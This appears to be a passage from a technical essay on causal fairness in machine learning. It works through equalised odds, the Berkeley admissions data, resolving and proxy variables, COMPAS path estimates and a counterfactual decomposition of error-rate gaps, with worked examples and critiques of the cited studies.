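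Enforcing equalised odds in a case like Scenario II also creates a cancellation, this time deliberately. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) considers a credit rating that lies between race and repayment. It shows that a predictor based on the rating can satisfy equalised odds only if it also takes race as an input, with exactly the weight needed to offset race's effect on the rating. If the rating varies more within one group than within the other, the lender must also add random noise to the first group's predictions. No noise is needed in Scenario II, but only because the two groups' ROC curves happen to match.

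A more practical objection to Scenario I is that its arrow from repayment to the financial record runs backwards in time. A lender sees the record before making the loan, and a future repayment can't cause a past record. Baer and colleagues raise this problem for a similar example, in which an advertiser uses visits to a website for programmers to predict who will click on a job advertisement. More realistically, being a programmer causes both the visits and the clicks. In lending, a hidden trait such as thrift might cause both the good record and the repayment. The record would then no longer satisfy equalised odds exactly, because people with the same outcome could differ in thrift, and thrift could differ between groups.

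This weakens the case for equalised odds as the natural remedy for profiling. But oblivious tests still could not rule out Scenario II, because the lender's best score would still be calibrated, and any calibrated score fits some version of that scenario.

### Three claims and what could settle them

It is easy to run together three claims about what data can't show. They have different proofs, and different evidence would overcome each limit.

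The narrowest claim is Hardt and colleagues' result that oblivious tests cannot tell Scenario I from Scenario II. An auditor who can see the formula or submit invented applications may quickly get past this limit. Changing only A, from −1 to 1, raises the score by 2 in Scenario I and leaves it unchanged in Scenario II. The check could fail if the lender in Scenario I used the language spoken at home instead of A, or bought a column that already contained the sum. The auditor therefore also needs to know what each input measures and who produced it.

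A trial that gave money to randomly chosen applicants could test the causal stories. In Scenario II, raising someone's wealth from 0 to 1 raises their chance of repaying from 50% to 88%. In Scenario I, tidying up someone's financial record would not change their chance of repaying, because the record is an effect of repayment, not a cause.

Running more tests on the same data is no substitute for knowing the causal structure. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that an algorithm is fair. Hardt and colleagues found a different limit, which would remain even for someone who knew the whole joint distribution of group, outcome and score.

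The second claim is broader and comes from Theorem 1. Even with every feature available, observational criteria cannot in general determine whether a predictor discriminates along unacceptable paths. Determining this also requires causal assumptions and a judgement about which paths are acceptable. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. In 1973, graduate programmes at Berkeley admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The difference largely disappeared within individual departments, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

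Suppose sex affects the choice of department, both may affect admission, and no hidden factor affects more than one of the three. We can then test for direct discrimination by checking whether sex and admission are independent within each department. If they are not, sex directly affects admission. Bhadane and colleagues compared four definitions of fairness for this case, including causal and counterfactual ones, and proved that the same data are compatible with each, so no data could favour one definition over another.

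The statistician William Kruskal objected in the 1970s that something unrecorded might influence both the choice of department and the decision. Comparing men and women within a department could then mislead, because department is a collider. Bhadane and colleagues allow for such a factor and use a weaker test, based on the instrumental-variable inequalities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995. For each department d, and with the sexes in either order, a world without direct discrimination must satisfy

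Pr(applies to d and gets in | man) + Pr(applies to d and is rejected | woman) ≤ 1.

To see why, let q be the share of all applicants whom department d would admit if they applied there. If there is no direct discrimination and no hidden factor is linked to sex, q is the same for men and women. The share of men who apply to d and get in can't exceed q, and the share of women who apply there and are rejected can't exceed 1 − q, so the sum of the two can't exceed 1. If 60% of male applicants to a small college applied to one department and got in, and 50% of female applicants applied there and were rejected, the sum would be 1.1. That would prove direct discrimination whatever the hidden factor was, provided it wasn't linked to sex.

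The weaker assumptions make the test much weaker. The sum can exceed 1 only if the share of men who apply to the department and the share of women who do so add up to more than 100%. That is very unlikely at a university with 101 departments, so a good deal of discrimination could go undetected. Bhadane and colleagues also proved that the data allow no stronger test in this setting, because any data that satisfy the inequalities fit some causal story without direct discrimination.

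Experiments can answer part of the question with fewer assumptions. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that nobody can randomly assign race or sex, but researchers can randomly assign a proxy, such as the name on a job application. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applications with typically white-sounding names received considerably more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. Such an experiment detects the influence of a name on one decision but, as Kilbertus notes, does not capture earlier discrimination that may have affected applicants' qualifications.

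The third claim, that an association between A and Y does not establish that A causes Y, is older than both theorems and does not follow from them. Group membership (A) affects repayment (Y) in both scenarios, directly in Scenario I and through wealth in Scenario II. If A were set to 1 for everybody, 88.1% of people would repay in either scenario.

Doubt about whether A causes Y comes instead from examples like marriage and income, where the graphs are Markov equivalent and no effects need to cancel out. A gap between racial groups is at least as hard to interpret. *Causal Humility* (2026) lists discrimination, prior disadvantage, measurement error, unequal opportunity and legitimate differences in qualifications as possible explanations, alone or combined.

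If the order of events does not show which story is true, one option is to assume that nothing in the graph causes A and that no hidden factor affects both A and Y. Intervening on A then gives the same result as conditioning on it, as Kilbertus and colleagues note for attributes with no causes in the graph, so the gap in repayment is the total effect of A. This assumption is easier to defend for sex at birth than for marital status. It is doubtful for race, because parents pass on both their race and some of their wealth, and wealth affects repayment.

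## Judging which causal paths are acceptable

Knowing the total effect of group membership on an outcome is not enough to tell whether a lender or a college has acted unfairly. The effect may operate through several causal paths, and people may accept some of them and object to others. The admissions figures from Berkeley are the standard example.

### Department choice at Berkeley

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) lists the six largest departments, which received more than a third of all applications.

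| Department | Women who applied | Men who applied | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% |
| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% |
| All six | 1,835 | 2,691 | 30% | 45% |

Women's overall admission rate was 15 points lower than men's, although women had the higher rate in four of the six departments. Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, and 51% of the men applied there, compared with 7% of the women. If men had chosen departments in the same proportions as women, their overall rate would have been 30%, the same as women's. Freedman and colleagues apply each sex's admission rates to the department choices of all applicants, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all of that four-point difference comes from department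 A.

In the usual causal graph, sex affects admission both directly and through department choice. If no hidden factor affects both department choice and admission, the table is good evidence against a large direct effect in men's favour. It does not show whether the path through department choice is acceptable.

Chiappa and Isaac describe three views of that route. The college might say that it isn't responsible for where people apply. Someone concerned with society as a whole might object that women avoided certain subjects because others had discouraged them. And if the college had cut admissions in the departments that women preferred, the arrow from department to admission would itself be unfair. All three views are consistent with the same table and the same graph.

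### Resolving variables

Kilbertus and colleagues based a definition on this judgement. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from A to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, only a direct arrow from sex to admission would count as unresolved discrimination at Berkeley. Otherwise, the path through department choice would count too.

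Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because every directed path from A is suspect until someone justifies it. Spurious paths are exempt because they carry no effect of A. Exempting them is also a substantive choice. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that definitions of health disparities include differences that arise through spurious paths.

The definition distinguishes between the two lenders, even though their records were identical. The table shows which of their scores exhibit unresolved discrimination. As before, R* is each lender's best score, R̃ is its equalised-odds score and X₂ is the financial record.

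| What people accept as resolving | Scenario I: R* = A + X₂ | Scenario I: R̃ = X₂ | Scenario II: R* = X₃ | Scenario II: R̃ = X₃ − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wealth (X₃) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repayment (Y) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether the best score counts as fair depends on the scenario only if people accept wealth as a reason for lending decisions. If they accept no such reasons, the definition becomes a causal version of demographic parity, under which the protected attribute A may not affect the score through any path.

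### Repayment as the only acceptable route

If the actual outcome Y is the only resolving variable, group membership is allowed to affect the prediction only through Y. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as a causal analogue of equalised odds, but a predictor can satisfy either criterion without satisfying the other.

The equalised-odds score in Scenario II meets the statistical criterion but fails the causal one, because A affects the score both directly and through wealth, and neither path passes through repayment.

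A lender can also meet the causal criterion and fail the statistical one. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 repayers are older and 500 are younger, and that 400 of the older repayers and 200 of the younger are married. The lender looks only at the length of each applicant's credit record, which depends on age but not on marriage, and approves 90% of the older repayers and 60% of the younger. The true positive rate is then 80% for married people and 67.5% for single people, so the lender violates equal opportunity even though marriage has no influence on the decision.

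Which version is better depends on the complaint. Single people may object that the lender turns away more of their reliable borrowers. That is true, yet the lender still satisfies the causal version. If they object instead that the lender penalises them for being single, they are wrong, even though the lender violates the statistical version.

A future repayment can't influence a forecast, so accepting repayment as a resolving variable changes nothing for a real lender. The causal version is then as strict as the causal counterpart of demographic parity. This version makes more sense in diagnosis. If sex affects the chance of having a tumour, and a tumour shows up on a scan, a program that reads the scan responds to sex only through the condition it is meant to detect.

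### Proxies

The sceptic's viewpoint can be demanding, because race or sex may affect nearly every feature that a lender records. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a "benevolent" viewpoint, which allows every path from A that does not pass through a proxy. A proxy is a variable that A affects and that people think should not influence the decision, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. An experimenter can change a proxy, unlike race itself, so the definition uses an intervention on the proxy.

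A score R exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

In other words, setting the proxy to a different value for everybody would not change the distribution of scores.

A linear example shows how a lender can achieve this. Let P measure how closely an applicant's accent matches the majority's, and let X be an interviewer's rating, which the accent influences. Group membership affects both, and N_P and N_X are independent noise with mean 0:

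P = α_P·A + N_P

X = α_X·A + βP + N_X

R = λ_P·P + λ_X·X.

If an experimenter sets P to p, substituting the equation for X into the equation for R gives

R = (λ_P + βλ_X)p + λ_X(α_X·A + N_X).

The proxy has no overall effect if the first bracket is zero, which means λ_P = −βλ_X. If β = 0.5 and λ_X = 2, then λ_P = −1. An extra point on the accent scale raises the interviewer's rating by half a point, which raises the score by one point, and the −P term cancels that increase. If the lender ignored accent, λ_P would be 0 and the score would still rise by one point. Deleting a proxy is enough only if no directed path leads from the proxy to another feature.

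The corrected score is 2(α_X·A + N_X), which can still differ between groups. If A is 1 or −1 and α_X = 1, the group averages are 2 and −2. Group membership might still affect the score through education, for example. The difference is acceptable from the benevolent viewpoint, but a sceptic would object unless education counted as a resolving variable.

The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of β, and Kilbertus and colleagues warn against estimating it from P and X alone. Suppose the two groups are the same size, α_P and α_X are both 1, and N_P has variance 1. A regression of X on P then gives a slope of 1 instead of 0.5, because accent is also correlated with group membership. The lender would set λ_P = −2, and applicants would lose a point for each extra point on the accent scale. Including A in the regression gives the correct slope in this example, so the lender needs data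 on the protected attribute to remove the influence of its proxy.

To remove unresolved discrimination, the lender may have to include A in the score. Suppose P is now a resolving variable, such as a relevant qualification, and the lender wants to remove only the influence that reaches X by other routes. It must either drop X, which also discards acceptable information, or add A to the score with a weight of −λ_X·α_X. On a literal reading of the definition, the second option still exhibits unresolved discrimination, because any direct arrow from A to the score counts, even one that cancels another influence.

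### A perfect prediction of an unfair record

Chiappa and Isaac used fair and unfair paths to reinterpret the COMPAS dispute. They start from research finding that police concentrate patrols and stops in a few neighbourhoods where a disproportionate number of residents are poor or not white. People who live there are more likely to have an arrest on record. Race therefore affects recorded reoffending (Y) through neighbourhood. The data omit neighbourhood, so the graph shows this route as a direct arrow from race to Y. Race also affects Y through prior arrests.

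If a tool predicted these records perfectly, so that Ŷ = Y, it would satisfy both equal error rates and calibration, but its predictions would contain every effect of unequal policing. Chiappa and Isaac conclude that both criteria are inappropriate if even one path from race to the record is unfair, and that the conflict between them is therefore "irrelevant".

Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, make the same point with police searches. If officers find contraband less often when they search minorities than when they search white people, they may be searching minorities on weaker suspicion. The comparison is informative because whether a person has contraband doesn't depend on the officer's judgement. But if a program learns from records of whom the police searched, the outcome it predicts already reflects the weaker suspicion, so equal precision is no longer evidence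 against discrimination.

The argument proves that the two criteria are not sufficient for fairness when the record is unfair, but not that the conflict between them is irrelevant. A fair tool might have to predict a better-chosen outcome and also make mistakes equally often in each group. A perfect predictor can't help decide whether it must do both, because the criteria never conflict when prediction is perfect.

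Replacing the record with a fairer one may not end the conflict either, because the impossibility results hold for any outcome whose base rates differ. Suppose biased policing explained half of the 12-point gap in Broward County, and a corrected record gave rates of 45% and 39%. Courts would still have to choose between calibrated scores and balanced ones. Chiappa and Isaac's conclusion holds only if unfair paths account for the whole gap, so that a corrected record would have equal base rates. Oneto and Chiappa are more cautious about the premise, calling the fairness of the paths "questionable".

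### Estimates for the COMPAS paths

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, estimated the size of the effect along each path. They compared white and non-white defendants and assumed no hidden factor distorts the relationships. The middle column of the table divides the gap in recorded reoffending by path, and the last column does the same for the gap in COMPAS's predictions. A positive number means the path raises the rate for non-white defendants.

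| Path from race | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 points (± 2.6) | 6.0 points (± 3.0) |
| Through juvenile offences, prior offences and the charge | 5.1 points (± 1.2) | 7.7 points (± 1.5) |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 points (± 1.5) | 3.8 points (± 1.6) |

These estimates give little support to the direct arrow from race to recorded reoffending, though an effect of two points in either direction would fit the data. Chiappa and Isaac's case therefore depends mainly on the path through criminal records. How unfair that path is depends on how much the records reflect policing rather than conduct, and the estimates do not separate the two.

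The six-point direct effect on predictions needs careful interpretation because race is not among COMPAS's inputs. The tool does use a long questionnaire, but the graph omits the answers, so the "direct" effect presumably includes influence that passes through them. Adding the answers to the graph would make some of this effect indirect, and people might then judge it differently. *Causal Humility* gives this as a general reason for caution, since an analyst's choice of variables can change which paths look direct.

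Calling a path fair also doesn't determine how much influence may pass through it. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that a decision-maker can discriminate through a permitted path if nothing limits its use, as in redlining. As a limit, Plečko and Bareinboim propose that the effect of A on the prediction along a permitted path should equal its effect on the actual outcome along the same path. By this standard, if a court accepted criminal records as a fair basis for prediction, the records should add about 5.1 points to the predicted gap. In COMPAS they add 7.7, so the tool might fail even under the more permissive label.

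Plečko and Bareinboim also trained new predictors on the same data with different sets of permitted paths. When they permitted none, the groups' average predictions were closest together and calibration was worst. When they permitted the paths through criminal records, age and sex, the averages were furthest apart and calibration was best. They conclude that demographic parity and calibration are two ends of a spectrum, and that the choice of permitted paths determines where on it a predictor should lie.

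This explains the disagreement better than calling it irrelevant does, although the explanation concerns demographic parity and not the equal error rates that ProPublica wanted. It doesn't end the disagreement, because people who argued about criteria can still argue about whether prior arrests are an acceptable reason for a higher score.

### Who decides which paths are fair

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but not whether those effects are fair. Chiappa and Isaac say that labelling a path fair or unfair takes careful ethical and sociological thought and may be impossible from the data alone. They add that a path may be only partly fair. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* treats the need for labels as an advantage, because it makes people state their value judgements openly. In the Berkeley admissions case, for example, the argument shifts from the 15-point gap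 in admission rates to why women chose certain departments.

The law already makes some of these judgements. *Mind the Gap* (2024) interprets American employment law in causal terms. In its interpretation, the rule against disparate treatment forbids a direct effect of the protected attribute. The rule on disparate impact also covers indirect effects, but lets employers use a variable correlated with the attribute if the business needs it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected an employer's high-school diploma requirement because it excluded black applicants at a higher rate and the employer had not shown that the jobs required a diploma. A diploma might well be a resolving variable for a teaching post, so whether a feature is resolving depends on what it is used for. Courts have not ruled on most of the paths in a typical causal graph, though. Plečko and Bareinboim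 had to imagine a ruling for COMPAS, and they call their choice arbitrary.

In other cases the purpose of a decision makes it fairly clear whether a causal path is acceptable. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) discusses exam questions. If two groups answer a mathematics question differently because they differ in mathematical ability, ability is a resolving variable, since the exam exists to measure it. If equally able students answer differently because of their group, the direct path from group to answer is unfair. These judgements apply only to the exam, and don't imply that the schooling that produced the difference in ability was fair.

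Surveys are another possible source of judgments about which causal paths are acceptable. Kilbertus describes studies that asked people which features a tool like COMPAS may fairly use and examined how the answers varied with demographics and personal experience. Such surveys can show where people agree, but they can't show that the majority is right, especially if the people affected by the tool's mistakes are a minority.

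Another objection is that looking for unfair paths permits too much. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) considers trial decisions based on income. If racial discrimination in hiring caused a gap in incomes, the path from race through income to the verdict is objectionable. But convicting people because of their incomes would be unfair even if the gap had an innocent cause. The objection is sound against anyone who judges a path only by its history. It has less force against Kilbertus and colleagues, since people can refuse to treat income as a resolving variable in a trial even if no wrongdoing produced the gap.

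People may also disagree about which causal arrows exist before they judge which paths are acceptable. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two observers with different causal models of the same approval data. One has a direct arrow from sex to the outcome and the other does not. At one cut-off, the first model implies that setting everyone's sex to female would give an approval rate 45 percentage points lower than setting it to male. The second implies a rate about 10 points higher. The paper describes a preference for either model as a normative judgement. That seems too strong where evidence could show whether an arrow exists, but such evidence is often missing in practice.

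Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject the idea that causal paths from sex can be separated. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that one arrow could in principle be changed without disturbing the others. In the Berkeley case, this requires sex to be a trait that exists independently of department choice and causes it. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. On their view, an analyst who holds such features fixed to isolate the "direct effect of sex" leaves out much of what makes sex discrimination wrong.

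Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, replies to a similar argument about race, using the example of a prosecutor who reads an arrest file. A researcher could compare the prosecutor's decisions about a black and a white person who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. The researcher could also compare decisions about a black person arrested in Brownsville and a white person arrested on the rich and largely white Upper East Side. Leavitt shows that both comparisons are well-defined causal effects and that one randomised experiment can measure both.

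The choice can change the result. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on political candidates, he found no detectable preference among Hispanic voters for a Hispanic candidate if all other traits were equal, but he did find one if those traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society. His reply works best for experiments in which researchers control what the decision-maker sees. It is less suited to the Berkeley data, because nobody randomised the applications. Researchers must also still decide which influences are morally acceptable, as they must under the approach of Kilbertus and colleagues. Holding the place of arrest equal treats its influence as acceptable, much like calling it a resolving variable, while letting it vary counts that influence as part of the effect of race.

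## Splitting an error-rate gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

Anyone who objects to a particular causal path will want to know how much of a gap in error rates comes from it. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* describes equalised odds as useful for detecting disparities but not for explaining them. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, proposed a formula that divides the gap into parts for the direct, indirect and spurious paths. Their motivation was partly legal. A plaintiff in an American discrimination case must connect a statistical disparity to a particular practice, so unequal error rates alone do not establish liability.

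### Three lenders with the same gap

The opening example has three variables that always take the same value. In lending terms, suppose every married applicant (A = 1) is older (Z = 1) and has a high income (W = 1), while every single applicant (A = 0) is younger (Z = 0) and has a low income (W = 0). Marriage raises income. Age affects who is married, but marriage can't change anyone's age.

Three lenders each approve every married defaulter and no unmarried ones, so each has a gap of 1 in false positive rates. The first lender approves people because they are married, so its gap comes from the direct path. The second approves people because their income is high, so its gap comes from an indirect path. The third approves people because they are older, so its gap comes from a spurious path.

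### The counterfactual error rates

To separate these cases, Zhang and Bareinboim compare a classifier's predictions with those it would make in hypothetical situations. Let V be all the classifier's inputs except A, and let V(a) be the values those inputs would have if A were set to a and the outcome were held at y. Then Ŷ(a, V(a′)) is the prediction a person would get if the classifier read A as a but the other inputs had the values V(a′).

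The counterfactual direct error rate is the change in single defaulters' approval rate if the lender treated them as married while their incomes and ages stayed the same:

direct₀→₁ = Pr(Ŷ(1, V(0)) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ(0, V(0)) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y).

The counterfactual indirect error rate is the change if the lender still treated them as single, but their incomes became what they would have been in marriage:

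indirect₀→₁ = Pr(Ŷ(0, V(1)) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ(0, V(0)) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y).

The counterfactual spurious error rate is the difference that would remain between the married and single defaulters if all of them had been single:

spurious₀→₁ = Pr(Ŷ(0, V(0)) = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ(0, V(0)) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y).

Marital status has the same value for everyone in this last comparison, so any difference must come from other ways the groups differ, such as age. The definitions concern false positive rates when y = 0, as here, and true positive rates when y = 1.

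If an input is an effect of the outcome, like the financial record in Scenario I, holding the outcome at y stops the direct and indirect parts from including any influence that group membership has through actual repayment.

### The formula and its proof

Let ER be the gap in error rates, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y). The "causal explanation formula" is

ER = direct₀→₁ − indirect₁→₀ − spurious₁→₀.

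The last two terms measure changes in the reverse direction, from 1 to 0. The proof needs four probabilities, which lead from one group's actual rate to the other's by changing one thing at a time:

p₁ = Pr(Ŷ(0, V(0)) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y), the actual rate for single applicants

p₂ = Pr(Ŷ(1, V(0)) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y), after changing how the classifier reads A

p₃ = Pr(Ŷ(1, V(1)) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y), after also changing the other inputs that A affects

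p₄ = Pr(Ŷ(1, V(1)) = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), the actual rate for married applicants.

The gap is p₄ − p₁. Adding and subtracting p₂ and p₃ gives

p₄ − p₁ = (p₂ − p₁) + (p₃ − p₂) + (p₄ − p₃).

The first bracket is direct₀→₁. The other two are the negatives of the reversed indirect rate, p₂ − p₃, and the reversed spurious rate, p₃ − p₄. The argument holds whatever the form of the classifier or the causal model.

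| The lender uses | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | direct₀→₁ | indirect₁→₀ | spurious₁→₀ | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status (A) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Income (W) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 − (−1) − 0 = 1 |
| Age (Z) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1 |

The formula also distinguishes the two lenders whose records were identical. With the best score and a cut-off of 0, both have a false positive gap of 47.7 points. In Scenario I, the direct part is the entire gap, because the lender would approve the same share of defaulters in both groups if it treated everyone's group as high and left their financial records unchanged. In Scenario II, the direct part is zero, because the lender uses only wealth.

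Large parts can also cancel out, leaving a gap of zero. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* gives a hypothetical example in which a jury convicts black defendants more readily, but prosecutors bring weaker cases against black people. Suppose the jury convicts 20 of 100 innocent white defendants who face strong but misleading evidence. It convicts 30 of 100 innocent black defendants who face equally strong evidence, and acquits another 50 who face weak evidence. The false positive rate is 20% in both groups. But if the jury treated the innocent white defendants as it treats black ones, it would convict 30% of them. The direct part of the gap is therefore 10 points, and the weaker cases contribute −10 points.

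### What conditioning on the outcome does

Earlier formulas of this type, including one by the same researchers, split the gap in overall prediction rates. Error rates are harder to split because they are calculated only among people with a particular outcome, and the outcome is often a collider. In Zhang and Bareinboim's graph for COMPAS, race, prior convictions, age and sex all affect reoffending, so looking only at people who did not reoffend can create new correlations among these factors.

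Suppose two groups each contain 100 older and 100 younger defendants. In group 0, 25% of the older and 50% of the younger defendants reoffend. In group 1, the figures are 40% and 80%. The non-reoffenders are then 75 older and 50 younger people in group 0, and 60 older and 20 younger people in group 1. A classifier that predicts reoffending for every younger defendant has a false positive rate of 40% in group 0 and 25% in group 1. This 15-point gap is entirely spurious. It exists even though the groups have the same age mix and the classifier ignores group membership.

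To show which variables become related once Y is known, Zhang and Bareinboim remove Y from the graph and join those variables with two-headed arrows. In one of the three reviews NIPS published of their paper, *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), the reviewer called the original explanation of this step a category mistake, because learning an outcome can't change the mechanisms that produced it. Zhang and Bareinboim replied that the new graph only highlights pathways and doesn't modify any mechanism. The reviewer found that reasonable, but pointed out that the submitted paper had described "extra mechanisms". The published version refers to a change in information flow instead.

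The same reviewer asked whether conditioning on Y is a good idea at all. Zhang and Bareinboim do it because they want to explain violations of equalised odds, which itself conditions on Y. This makes the method appropriate for people who already care about error rates, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to care about them.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* sets the outcome by intervention instead. For innocent defendants, it requires

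Pr(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1), do(Y = 0)) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0), do(Y = 0)).

This criterion adds up all the influence of A that does not pass through Y and ignores spurious paths. The age-based classifier above satisfies it, despite the 15-point gap. The paper supports the criterion with an example of courts in two counties that treat youth as evidence of violence. Christians are younger than Muslims in one county and older in the other, so the gap in false convictions has opposite signs, and it would be odd to call the same practice biased against both religions. The courts might still be wrong to convict people for being young, but that objection is separate from religious bias.

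Zhang and Bareinboim show in an appendix that, in the COMPAS graph, the usual "natural" direct effect is an average of their conditional direct effects over all combinations of group and outcome. It can therefore be zero even when the conditional effects are not, because an effect among reoffenders can cancel an opposite one among non-reoffenders. In a simulation, they also trained a classifier with a limit on counterfactual unfairness, meaning how far predictions would change if the protected attribute were different. The gap in its true positive rates still had a direct part of −0.102 and an indirect part of 0.096, because the limit applied only to the two combined.

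### When data can supply the parts

Someone who knows the full causal model can calculate all three parts. With only a graph and a data set, the parts involve counterfactuals that nobody observes. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the data are sufficient if there is a set C of recorded variables that meets three conditions:

- C contains every input that neither A nor Y affects.
- C contains no variable on a causal path from A or Y to another input, including that input itself, and nothing that such a variable affects.
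- C blocks every non-causal path between A or Y and those other inputs.

The full COMPAS classifier, with race, prior convictions, age and sex as inputs, fails the last condition. Prior convictions (W) directly affect reoffending (Y), so an arrow runs from W to Y. Traced from Y to W, this arrow is a non-causal path, and it can't be blocked because it has no variable in the middle to condition on. The same problem arises with any input that A affects and that directly affects the outcome, which includes many useful predictors.

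The quantity p₃ is hard to estimate because it depends on the prior convictions that white non-reoffenders would have had if they had been black. The records of black non-reoffenders don't show this, because they cover only people who did not reoffend with the convictions they had. Some white non-reoffenders might have reoffended with the additional convictions, and these people would have no counterparts among black non-reoffenders.

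If the classifier does not use prior convictions, age and sex together are enough for C. With f(a, z) for the chance of a positive prediction, the direct part of the false positive gap is

Σ_z [f(1, z) − f(0, z)] × Pr(Z = z | A = 0, Y = 0).

Zhang and Bareinboim therefore suggest choosing features one at a time and skipping any that would make the conditions fail. They then train the most accurate classifier that keeps each part within a chosen limit.

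For the direct part, this is stricter than necessary. The imagined change leaves white non-reoffenders with the prior convictions they actually have, so an auditor who can run the full classifier can change the race on each of their records and count how many predictions change:

Σ_{w,z} [f(1, w, z) − f(0, w, z)] × Pr(W = w, Z = z | A = 0, Y = 0).

Every term in the direct part comes from the classifier or the data. Subtracting the direct part from the gap leaves the indirect and spurious parts combined. The conditions are needed only to separate the indirect part from the spurious part, or to calculate the direct effect for people whose other inputs would also have to change.

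### The synthetic experiment

Zhang and Bareinboim first tested the method on artificial data from a causal model they fully specified. All the variables are binary, and the graph is the COMPAS graph with one extra variable that all the others affect. They compared an unconstrained classifier with two others. They limited one to half the unconstrained classifier's total gap, and in the other they halved the direct, indirect and spurious parts separately.

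| Classifier | Accuracy | Total gap | Direct part | Indirect and spurious parts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 90.4% | −0.476 | 0.381 | −0.857 |
| Total gap halved | 90.4% | −0.238 | 0.620 | −0.858 |
| Each part halved | 90.1% | −0.238 | 0.191 | −0.430 |

Halving the total gap raised the direct part from 0.381 to 0.620. The other parts hardly changed, so the classifier had moved closer to equal error rates by giving more weight to the protected attribute. Limiting each part separately produced the same total gap with a much smaller direct part, but lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

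The published settings or results must contain a mistake. With the settings Zhang and Bareinboim list, people with A = 0 and Y = 0 make up 41% of the population. A gap of −0.476 means at least 47.6% of them are false positives. These false positives alone would make up 19.5% of the population, but an accuracy of 90.4% allows a total error rate of only 9.6%.

Scenario II shows that the effect is real without needing a simulation. Its equalised-odds score, wealth minus A, has no error-rate gap, but it approves 15.9% of defaulters in the low-repayment group and would approve only 0.1% of them if their group were entered as high-repayment. The direct part therefore goes from zero to about −16 points, which offsets 16 points from the other paths.

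Whether this is a fault depends on what the direct part offsets. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* describes a city where black people live closer to high-crime areas because of segregation, so witnesses see innocent black people near crime scenes more often. A court could correct for this by giving such testimony less weight against black defendants. This would introduce a direct effect of race, but innocent people of both races would then face the same risk of conviction, and the paper treats the result as fair. A separate limit on the direct part would rule out the correction. Such limits make sense for someone who objects to each path in itself rather than to the total disadvantage.

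### The COMPAS experiment

In their second experiment, Zhang and Bareinboim trained classifiers to predict reoffending among the black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. An unconstrained classifier with race, prior convictions, age and sex as inputs was 74.6% accurate and had a false positive gap of −0.077. Limiting the gap to 0.01 in either direction brought it to −0.005 and reduced accuracy to 73.7%. They did not report the direct parts of these gaps because the classifiers fail the conditions for estimation.

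They then dropped prior convictions. The direct part was −0.066 without any constraint, 0.015 when they limited the total gap, and −0.001 when they limited the direct part itself to 0.01. Accuracy in the last case was 72.1%.

The difference of 2.5 percentage points from the original classifier combines the effect of removing direct discrimination with the effect of dropping prior convictions. Dropping them was unnecessary, because a classifier that uses prior convictions, age and sex but not race has no direct path, so its direct part is zero by Zhang and Bareinboim's theorem. The improvement from 0.015 to −0.001 is also small for a test of the method. It is less than the margin of error of 3 percentage points that Plečko and Bareinboim later gave for the direct effect of race on COMPAS's overall predictions.

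The signs are also puzzling. Under the paper's coding, a negative gap means black non-reoffenders had a lower false positive rate than white ones. ProPublica found the opposite for COMPAS itself, so the researchers may have swapped the groups in the experiment.

### The reviewers' other objections

Another NIPS reviewer accepted the formula as technically correct but found the reversed terms unintuitive, and doubted that a decomposition that doesn't simply add up would help in practice. The minus signs are mostly a matter of presentation, because the formula can be written as an ordinary sum, (p₂ − p₁) + (p₃ − p₂) + (p₄ − p₃). The figures in the synthetic experiment add up only if the signs have already been changed in this way.

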